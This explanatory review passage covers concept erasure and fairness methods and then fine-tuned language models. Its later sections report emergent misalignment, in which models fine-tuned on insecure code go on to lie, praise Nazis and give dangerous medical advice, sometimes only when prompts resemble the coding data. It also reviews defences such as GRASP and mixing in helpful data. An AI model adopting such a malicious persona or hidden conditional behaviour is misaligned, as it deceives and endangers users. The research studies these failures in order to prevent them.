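*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a formula. It proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every value of the concept. Suppose the concept is gender. A linear classifier's average score for men equals its score on the average feature vector for men, and the same holds for women. If the two vectors are identical, both groups have the same average score. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, each group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score,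 so the classifier cannot beat a constant guess of that score. This proves that equal averages are sufficient, which is one half of the result.

The formula finds the smallest change to the features, in mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

Here μ is the overall average and *W* rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *P* keeps only the directions in which the rescaled features correlate with the concept, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original features. For a concept with two values, it removes one direction.

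This smaller change mattered when the researchers repeated the earlier experiment on BERT, a language model, with parts of speech as the concept. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Null-space projection removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The damage to BERT's word predictions was greatest when the researchers edited layer 6 with null-space projection, but layer 11 with LEACE, so the earlier result partly reflected the removal method.

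The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example of a feature that is 0 for every woman and +2 or −2 for men, the averages already match, so LEACE would change nothing. A nonlinear probe or the later layers of a deep network could still identify every man.

Removing a correlation also doesn't make the features ignore the concept. The formula turns the four faces' features into (2, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (−2, 0). The first number is now the task feature plus the concept feature, which is the diagonal projection again at a different scale. The original task feature was correlated with gender in this small dataset, and LEACE cancelled the correlation by adding gender to it.

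An experiment with short biographies also shows the difference between a guarantee about features and fair predictions. A classifier predicted each person's profession from BERT features. The measure of bias was the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession.

| Features and head | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original features, original head | 79.3% | 0.198 |
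| After LEACE, original head | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, new head | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Fitting a new head brought back much of the gap. LEACE had equalised the average features of men and women overall, but the averages could still differ within a profession, such as between male and female nurses, and a linear head can use those differences.

### The cost of nonlinear erasure

*LEACE* argues that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the features is probably impossible without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. It also notes that, in the worst case, the features could hide a concept as thoroughly as encryption does, so a probe's failure would be little evidence that the concept is gone.

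Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier erasure methods, including one that fine-tunes the encoder against an adversary, on language-model features. They trained several kinds of nonlinear probe on each set of features and reported the result of the most accurate one. On fine-tuned BERT features, the best earlier method still left the probe 12 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset. Two of the three datasets came from the tweet collection that Elazar and Goldberg had used to study race.

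Their own method minimises a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. LEACE removes the covariance between the features and the concept. This criterion instead adds up squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of each, and with suitable functions it is zero only when the two are independent. For *n* examples, the estimate is

trace(*KHLH*) / *n*²

where *K* and *L* contain the similarities between every pair of examples, in features and in concept respectively, and *H* subtracts the averages. The method alternates between training a small encoder to lower this number and rearranging its output so that information useful for the task is easier to keep.

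It brought the nonlinear probes close to chance on all three datasets. On the tweets, it lost little accuracy when it could use the task labels and noticeably more when it could not. For gender in the biographies, features from the larger DeepSeek model lost less task accuracy than those from BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from how a particular model mixes the two kinds of information, not from the task itself.

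The loss of task accuracy also depends on the data used for erasure. The experiments varied the share of each racial group within each sentiment class, up to splits such as 80% to 20% (κ = 0.8). More skewed samples led to a greater loss of task accuracy at a given level of erasure. The proposed explanation is that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how the features and the concept are related.

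Two studies also found limits to concept erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removes a chosen number of dimensions from the features. Removing a few made the concept much harder to recover, but strong erasure often required removing many. Beyond a certain point, removing more hid little more of the concept and greatly reduced task accuracy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the transformed features and the concept. It derives the conditions under which this is possible and a bound on how much of the original information can remain.

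A simple calculation shows why such a bound must exist. Suppose the original features record only a person's age group and gender, and κ is 0.8 with equal numbers in each class. Age group has one bit of entropy, but only 0.72 bits once gender is known. Features that are independent of gender can therefore carry at most 0.72 bits about age group, however good the erasure method is.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this trade-off on artificial data by gradually strengthening the link between the concept and one of three useful features. Predictions of the concept stayed at chance throughout, and the two unrelated features remained almost perfectly recoverable. The linked feature became steadily harder to recover, because keeping all of it would have made the concept predictable again.

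## Should features be independent of a concept that correlates with the label?

Hiding gender completely costs accuracy whenever age and gender are correlated. Researchers disagree about whether that cost is worth paying.

The case for independence is that no head can misuse a concept that the features do not reveal. Some studies also report fairer predictions. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained sentiment classifiers on tweets with a κ of 0.8 between sentiment and the author's estimated race. The classifier recognised the true sentiment more often for one group than for the other. Adding an adversary cut this gap from 31.0 to 22.2 percentage points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.3%.

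The argument against independence is that it removes real evidence about the label. Suppose wrinkles depend only on age. Among the 1,000 faces, 80% of the men are old but only 20% of the women, so men are more likely to have wrinkles, and an encoder that hid gender completely would have to hide wrinkles too. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make this argument about medical and demographic data in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*. They accept that networks can misuse demographic information but think engineers should limit that information to what accurate prediction requires.

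### Two kinds of invariance

Independence can mean two things. Write *z* for the features, *a* for the concept and *y* for the label.

- **Marginal invariance** means *p*(*z* | *a*) = *p*(*z*). The features of men, taken together, have the same distribution as those of women.
- **Class-conditional invariance** means *p*(*z* | *y*, *a*) = *p*(*z* | *y*). The features of old men have the same distribution as those of old women, and the same holds for young men and young women.

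An adversary trained on every face, but not given the labels, pushes the encoder towards marginal invariance. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, point out that engineers can change this by choosing the adversary's training data. If the adversary is trained only on old faces, the encoder has to make gender unpredictable only among old people.

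The head's only input is the features, so its predictions inherit whichever property the features have. Under marginal invariance, the head predicts "old" for equal shares of men and women, which the fairness literature calls demographic parity. Under class-conditional invariance, it has the same error rate on old men as on old women, and the same error rate on young men as on young women, which is called equalized odds.

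The two goals conflict when the label rates differ. Suppose a head predicts "old" for 90% of old people and 10% of young people, whatever their gender. Among the 1,000 faces, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are old, so it predicts "old" for 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the men but 26% of the women.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive an identity that covers every such case. Applied to these predictions, it is

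difference in "old" predictions = *p*ₘ*d*ₒ + (1 − *p*ₘ)*d*ᵧ + (*p*ₘ − *p*_w)*s*

Here *p*ₘ and *p*_w are the shares of men and women who are old. *d*ₒ is the difference between old men and old women in how often the head predicts "old", and *d*ᵧ is the same difference for young people. The signal *s* is how much more often the head predicts "old" for old women than for young women. In the example, *d*ₒ and *d*ᵧ are zero and *s* is 0.8, so the gap between 74% and 26% is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

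If both kinds of invariance held, every term except the last would be zero, so the signal would also have to be zero unless men and women had the same label rate. Approximate invariance allows some signal. For a signal of 0.8 on these faces, the gap in "old" predictions and the larger of the two within-class gaps must add up to at least 0.48. Smola and Smola tested three kinds of fair encoder, including an adversarial one, and most kept much less signal than this limit allows. Much of the loss in practice may therefore come from the methods.

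### The minimum error under marginal invariance

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier predicts the positive label equally often for two groups, their error rates must add up to at least the difference in their label rates:

*e*ₘ + *e*_w ≥ |*p*ₘ − *p*_w|

Let *q* be the share of each gender that the classifier labels "old". Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women really are old, the classifier must be wrong about at least |0.8 − *q*| of the men and |0.2 − *q*| of the women. These add up to at least 0.6 for any *q*. At least one gender therefore has an error rate of 30% or more, and with equal numbers of men and women the average is also at least 30%. The rule that uses gender alone is wrong for only 20% of the same faces.

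Even a classifier given everyone's age could not do better. If it labeled 250 of the 500 men and 250 of the 500 women "old", it would have to mislabel 150 old men and 150 young women. It could instead classify every man correctly, but it would then have to mislabel 60% of the women.

The bound disappears when the label rates are equal, and it does not apply to class-conditional invariance. Features that record only age satisfy that condition perfectly. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) similarly notes that requiring equal overall error rates does not rule out a perfect classifier. Zhao and Gordon also show that marginal invariance helps to bring the two groups' error rates together if the best decision rules for the groups are similar.

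### The costs of class-conditional invariance

A score is calibrated by group if, for example, 70% of the men with a score of 0.7 are old and so are 70% of the women. Class-conditional invariance usually prevents calibration by group when label rates differ between groups. Suppose a set of features is equally common among old and young people of either gender. Among the 1,000 faces, 80% of the men with those features are old, compared with 20% of the women, so no single score can be calibrated for both.

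*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Parikh and colleagues, argues that engineers can achieve equal error rates without imposing such a strict condition on the features. One way is to set a different threshold for each group, but this requires knowing each person's group when using the model.

Class-conditional invariance can also hide real differences within a class. If men with a disease tend to have more severe cases than women with it, the encoder must still produce the same distribution of features for both groups. The same features could then represent a severe case in a man and a mild one in a woman.

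### Testing both kinds

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets:

- Adult and the Dutch census, where the tasks are to predict high income and a high-level occupation, and the concept is sex.
- Communities & Crime, where the task is to predict which areas have high violent crime, and the concept is whether an area has an above-median share of Black residents.
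- A Taiwanese credit dataset, where the task is to predict default and the concept is sex.
- COMPAS, where the task is to predict reoffending and the concept is race.

They ran 1,800 experiments on these datasets, using the original label rates, equal rates, and rates pushed further apart by removing 50% or 75% of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. Another 60 runs used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to detect fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The concept in these runs was sex. In the condition reported below, they removed half of the women's positive images.

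The main results come from fair normalizing flows, a method that models the distribution of each group's features and trains the encoder to bring the distributions together. To test for leftover information, the researchers trained five independent probes on the tabular features, including boosted trees and small neural networks, and reported the most successful. The table shows results for the condition in which they removed half the positives from one group. Each cell lists ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order.

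| Dataset | AUROC | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
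| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

Marginal invariance nearly equalised the rates of positive predictions, as the theory implies. On the tabular data, it also lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 and widened the gap in error rates on every dataset except COMPAS. Class-conditional invariance lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 and narrowed that gap on every dataset except Communities & Crime, which has only 400 test rows. No model's total error fell below the theoretical minimum, which the researchers adjusted for any remaining gap in positive predictions.

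The Dutch results show how marginal invariance causes harm. A probe's AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.77 to 0.52 overall, but rose from 0.77 to 0.79 among people with the same label. The encoder had made the overall distributions match by treating men and women with the same label differently. On Adult, the scores overestimated women's chance of a high income by 12 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 11.

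The benefit of class-conditional invariance is less certain than the table suggests. An appendix table of individual runs gives different results under the same condition label. On Adult, it lists an AUROC of 0.84 and error gaps between 0.41 and 0.48, worse than ordinary training. On the other tabular datasets, it shows little or no improvement in the error gap. Other appendix tables, however, agree with the main results for Adult.

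### Why partial removal can help

The X-ray results are more favourable to marginal invariance, which roughly halved the error gap and lowered AUROC by only 0.01. Men's and women's label rates differed by only 8 to 10 percentage points in these test sets, so the theoretical minimum error was small. Ordinary training also exaggerated this difference, predicting disease 13 to 15 percentage points more often for men than for women.

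Marginal invariance reduced the error gap to 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly at medium strength, but the gap rose again to 0.05 for both at the highest strength. It seems that removing some information about sex corrected the exaggeration, and removing more began to create the opposite error.

Parikh and colleagues think this kind of partial removal explains many of the gains in earlier studies, though they did not rerun those studies to check. They had first tried gradient reversal on the X-rays, as well as a version designed for class-conditional invariance. With both methods, across eight adversary strengths and five runs, probes could still predict sex from the features with an AUROC of about 0.95. Even so, the error gap with ordinary gradient reversal was only 0.03 for edema and 0.04 for cardiomegaly. The adversary may have acted as a regulariser, discouraging the network from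 relying too heavily on sex without removing it from the features.

They also ran 51 configurations of many methods once each on the edema task. After LEACE, a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.96. Applying LEACE to a nonlinear expansion of the features stopped linear probes from predicting sex, but nonlinear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.91. The three settings of one nonlinear erasure method lowered the probes' AUROC to between 0.50 and 0.51, but AUROC for edema also fell, from 0.84 to about 0.75. The researchers caution that these trials do not establish general limits of the methods.

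### Combining removal with balancing

Balanced data remove the conflict between the two kinds of invariance. If half the men and half the women are old, then for each gender

*p*(*z* | *a*) = ½ *p*(*z* | old, *a*) + ½ *p*(*z* | young, *a*)

Under class-conditional invariance, both terms on the right are the same for men and women, so the left side is too, which is marginal invariance. Wrinkles are now equally common in men and women, so they don't help the adversary predict gender, and the encoder can keep them. The conflict with calibration also disappears, because the same features imply the same chance of being old for both genders.

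Marginal invariance does not guarantee class-conditional invariance, even in balanced data. A head could classify 90% of old men and 10% of young men as "old", but 60% of old women and 40% of young women. It would predict "old" for half of each gender, so its predictions alone would not help an adversary guess gender. But it would be wrong about 10% of men and 40% of women, so an adversary that is also given the label could use the predictions to help guess gender.

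The conflict returns if the label rates change after training. Suppose an encoder trained on balanced faces is applied to a population where κ is 0.8, but old men, old women, young men and young women each look the same as before. Class-conditional invariance still holds because it compares people only within a class, but marginal invariance fails because men are now mostly old and women mostly young. Parikh and colleagues confirmed this by training on equal label rates and testing on increasingly unequal ones. With class-conditional invariance, the error gap stayed low, going from 0.05 to 0.03, while the gap in positive predictions rose from 0.01 to 0.32. With marginal invariance, the gap in positive predictions rose from 0.02 to 0.19.

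A classifier that used only wrinkles would predict "old" more often for men if more of the men were old, so a growing gap in positive predictions between men and women doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on gender. The new population does cause calibration problems, and further adversarial training on its unbalanced data would again push the encoder to discard information about wrinkles.

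Makar and colleagues tested their reweighting method with an added penalty on the distance between the two groups' feature distributions, which serves the same purpose as an adversary. They calculated the penalty on the reweighted data, and proved that without the weights it can make the model less accurate. They trained the model to detect pneumonia in CheXpert images, using data in which 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives average AUROC over five runs.

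| Training method | Test data correlated as in training | Test data with no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Class-conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best when the correlation disappeared and almost matched reweighting when it remained. The class-conditional penalty suits the problem in theory even without reweighting, but Makar and colleagues suspect that small training batches contain too few examples of each class to estimate it reliably. The combination can still backfire when balancing makes the real evidence correlate with the concept, as in the earlier product-review example.

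Han and colleagues combined balancing with several adversaries trained to differ from one another. They used the tweets and a set of biographies, where the task was to predict a person's profession and the concept was gender. They froze the text encoders and trained only the layers on top. Accuracy is in per cent, and the gap is the typical difference between groups, in percentage points, in how often the classifier predicted the true label.

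| Method | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6 | 31.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | 81.1 | 12.6 |
| Subsampling | 71.9 | 23.2 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Reweighting | 74.0 | 21.5 | 74.7 | 7.4 |
| Adversaries and subsampling | 72.2 | 14.3 | 79.3 | 9.9 |
| Adversaries and reweighting | 74.6 | 18.9 | 74.1 | 7.2 |

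They describe the two defences as complementary, but in this table only the subsampling results on the tweets clearly support that. On the biographies, adding adversaries to balanced data made almost no difference. On the tweets, a simpler change worked better, which was to balance past the midpoint, to a κ of 0.4, without an adversary. This reduced the gap to 11.8 points with subsampling and 11.3 with reweighting. They chose 0.4 because it gave the best test results, so these figures are probably optimistic.

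Balancing only the adversary's data has given mixed results. On the Adult dataset, Beutel and colleagues found that an adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women improved fairness much more than one trained on the original mix, although accuracy fell further. Just 500 examples with known gender, 1.5% of the training data, were often enough for a significant effect. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) reports that reweighting the adversary's data within each class did not improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in any setting, and suggests this was because the main classifier was still learning from unbalanced data.

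Unequal label rates cause the same problem in domain adaptation, where adversarial removal was first used. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) added estimated weights to existing methods to correct for differences in label rates between two datasets. The weighted versions performed better than the originals, by a very large margin when the label rates were far apart.

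## Do the defences carry over to fine-tuned language models?

Engineers need to know which examples contain the spurious concept to balance a dataset or train an adversary, but with language models they often don't. The target data are texts that the model learns to imitate, and it can pick up their tone and attitude along with their content. The unwanted concept may be a broad trait, such as malice, that nobody has labelled. It may also be present in every example, so there is no rare group to collect or reweight.

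In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 answers to coding requests. The code in the answers had security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

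The intended lesson was to write insecure code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that a malicious persona was carried along with it, because the prompt used to generate the code had asked for hidden flaws, as if from someone concealing bad intentions. They write the model's behaviour as

P(answer | prompt) = Σ over personas P(answer | prompt, persona) · P(persona | prompt)

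Training on text from one persona makes that persona more likely for every prompt. Suppose a malicious persona gives harmful advice to half of the people who say they are bored, and a helpful one never does. If fine-tuning raises the malicious persona's probability from zero to 8%, then 4% of the answers to bored people become harmful, even though no training example mentioned boredom.

A control experiment supports this account. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Models trained on this version behaved normally on the standard test questions.

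Here the new data create the association, which then spreads to tasks that the source model used to handle well. Concept transfer normally goes the other way, from the source model into the new task. Language models can have both problems.

### Bias inherited from pre-training

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran an influential early test of whether fine-tuned models inherit bias from pre-training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with pronouns removed, and to detect toxicity in about 130,000 Wikipedia comments. Before fine-tuning, they changed the model's bias by removing gender directions from its word vectors, adding noise, or skipping pre-training.

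None of this changed the occupation classifier much. However strongly the word vectors were debiased, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. In a regression, the share of women in each occupation's fine-tuning biographies explained far more of the final bias than the pre-trained model's bias did.

Rebalancing the data by equalising the pronouns within each occupation nevertheless left the pattern of bias almost unchanged (correlation 0.94). Steed and colleagues point out that resampling does not alter the wording of the biographies. In the toxicity task, they deleted every fine-tuning comment that mentioned identity terms such as "gay". The pre-trained model's biases still correlated at 0.93 with the original ones, compared with 0.09 for a model without pre-training. Some of the bias must therefore have come from pre-training.

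Other results are more favourable to correcting the source model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that debiasing a model on one task can reduce bias after it is fine-tuned on another. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who has difficulty repaying loans. Classifiers built on these models for tasks such as predicting income were fairer in most settings. Augmenting the task data with counterfactual examples improved fairness further, so the two corrections seem to complement each other.

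Bias also persists when people adapt a model by prompting, which leaves its weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. They measured how much more often each model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94.

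A high correlation does not mean the bias stayed the same size. When the prompt for Llama 3 8B included 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, weighted towards the most biased occupations, average bias fell from 27.8% to 15.1%. The correlation with the original bias was still above 0.9 because the same occupations remained the most biased. The same caution applies to the correlations that Steed and colleagues report.

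Two studies of other biases also suggest that these come mainly from pre-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped instruction data between models and found that their cognitive biases depended more on the pre-trained model than on the instructions. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied arbitrary preferences, such as always choosing the monarch when asked for a random butterfly. Preferences that persisted when the wording changed mostly dated from pre-training. Further fine-tuning reduced them by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for preferences that did not persist. But the latter were initially more than twice as common, so the proportional reductions may have been similar.

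### Mixing in ordinary examples

The simplest data-side defence against emergent misalignment is to add ordinary, helpful conversations to the fine-tuning data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tests this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with four harmful datasets. The added conversations made up 5% of the data. In one version, the researchers chose these conversations at random. In another, they left out refusals and favoured answers to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did.

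They compared this with two defences that act on the model itself. One penalises the fine-tuned model for giving different probabilities from the original. The other adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low, and to questions in the dataset's own domain, which should stay high if the model has learned the intended task.

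| Defence | Code, general | Code, own domain | Legal advice, general | Legal advice, own domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 51.6 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| Random conversations | 0.6 | 51.7 | 2.3 | 21.2 |
| Selected conversations | 0.3 | 52.8 | 0.8 | 21.7 |
| Penalty on change | 0.4 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| "Evil" direction | 0.1 | 51.3 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

Mixing in selected conversations did almost as well as the best alternative on general questions and interfered less with the intended task, though each figure comes from a single run.

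The added conversations show the model being helpful on subjects other than code, but every coding example still comes from the malicious persona, so the mixture is not rebalanced in the strict sense. A model can fit it by being malicious only when a prompt looks like the coding data.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations in different proportions. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to the same questions to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

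Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. With the Python instruction, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.41%. The control with legitimate requests produced more misalignment than it first appeared to. When the researchers worded the test questions like those requests, a GPT-4.1 model trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

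### Rewriting the examples

When the spurious concept is visible in the text, engineers can replace it. Consider the puzzle "All cats are reptiles. Tom is a cat. Is Tom a reptile?" The correct answer is yes, but a model that relies on what it knows about cats may say no. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, remove the familiar content in three steps:

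1. A language model, guided by two or three worked examples, finds the events in each problem and replaces them with placeholders.
2. A program assigns random capital letters to the placeholders, so that no letter goes with a particular answer. The puzzle becomes "All A are B. C is A. Is C B?"
3. The model being trained learns from the rewritten problems. At test time, new problems go through the same conversion.

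They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and tested it on puzzles with familiar content, puzzles with events swapped to contradict common sense, and puzzles with nonsense words. These results are percentages for models trained to write out their reasoning.

| Training | Familiar | Contradicts common sense | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
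| 100 examples, rewritten | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| 90% of the data, original | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| 90% of the data, rewritten | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |

With little data, rewriting lowered accuracy on familiar puzzles by 12 points. With most of the dataset, it barely lowered that accuracy, and accuracy on puzzles that contradicted common sense rose by 19 points. Adding more of the original data had barely helped on the puzzles that contradicted common sense, so fine-tuning alone did not overwrite the inherited associations.

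On CLadder, a harder test of causal reasoning, rewriting with 100 examples raised accuracy on the problems that contradicted common sense from 68.9% to 78.0%, but it made little difference with most of the data. Gui and Ji had found little sign of inherited bias on CLadder in the first place.

The method suits logic problems because the events' names don't affect the answer. It would not help with insecure code, where the malicious persona is not a word or phrase to replace. Gui and Ji compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and larger models, but not with rebalancing or adversarial removal.

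### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to the unwanted concept. If *v* is such a direction, with length 1, they replace each activation *h* during fine-tuning with

*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

Training then cannot reduce its loss by using whatever the model represents along *v*. This resembles linear erasure, but it happens during training. Unlike adversarial removal, it doesn't involve training against a second network, but someone still has to recognise the concept among the candidate directions.

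Gilligan-Lee and colleagues introduced GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), which finds the direction without labels. It works with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction, Δ*W*, to each of many weight matrices:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual and save the corrections.
2. For each Δ*W*, find the output direction *u* and input direction *v* that account for the largest part of the change. These are its top singular vectors.
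3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the original model. At every step, remove the part of the gradient *G* that lies along this pattern, replacing it with *G* − (*u*ᵀ*Gv*)*uv*ᵀ.

For example, let *u* and *v* both be (1, 0). If the gradient has rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), the method sets the 5 to zero and keeps the rest. An original weight of 0.7 in that position therefore stays at 0.7.

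The unwanted persona should dominate Δ*W* because every example pushes the model towards it in the same way, while the task pulls in many directions, such as different kinds of security flaw. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the match between the top pattern and the true one is at least

1 − 2*m* / (*s*√*r*)

where *s* is the average strength of the persona's push, *m* is the size of the average task gradient, and *r* is the number of directions over which the task is spread. A perfect match is 1. If *r* is 25 and *m* is a tenth of *s*, the match is at least 0.96. If *m* equals *s*, the guarantee falls to 0.6. The proof assumes that the persona is much the stronger of the two, which the researchers justify by arguing that a safety-trained model finds malice surprising and so has a lot to learn from it.

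### Results on three datasets

The first test used the insecure code and a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Each model answered each of eight general questions 100 times. All figures are percentages. The last column is the share of held-out coding tasks on which the model wrote insecure code, as intended.

| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
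| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, two versions | 0.5 and 2.4 | – | 84.8 and 87.3 |
| Gradient projection with labels, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP eliminated the measured misalignment and even did better than a version that found the direction from labelled answers. It beat concept ablation on the intended task only after a third epoch; after two, it scored between the two ablation versions.

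The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the second dataset, which contained 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice. Misalignment on general questions was 2.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with GRASP, and both models scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the intended style. Using GRASP's direction to ablate activations during training reduced misalignment only to 1.3% but raised the style score to 2.85.

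The third dataset contained 3,407 financial posts collected from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score for right-leaning text on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it only to 0.397. The score for useful financial content fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

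### Why stop new reliance instead of deleting the concept?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the problem is a model's reliance on the concept rather than the concept itself. A model may need to represent malicious intent to recognise an attack, for instance, so deleting that representation could damage useful abilities. GRASP leaves the representation in place and prevents fine-tuning from strengthening the model's reliance on it, whereas adversarial removal tries to make the concept unreadable whether or not the model uses it. A probe might well find a representation of malicious intent in a model trained with GRASP, and that would not count as a failure.

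The medical experiment partly supports this argument. Ablating the direction while the finished model answered questions cut misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 general questions. Ablation during training did not cause these problems, so the harm may depend on when the direction is ablated.

GRASP blocks new changes along one pattern and leaves the original weights untouched, so it cannot remove a bias that the source model already had. The balanced target data in the CelebA experiments had to correct that kind of bias.

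Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not compare GRASP with rebalancing, mixing in ordinary conversations, or adversarial removal. The results of Kaczér and colleagues on insecure code cannot replace this comparison, because they come from a different model and training set-up. A fair comparison would also need extra data, because every insecure-code example has the same persona and an adversary trained only on those examples could not learn to distinguish personas. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested GRASP only on general questions, without the coding cues that exposed hidden misalignment in the models of Dubiński and colleagues.
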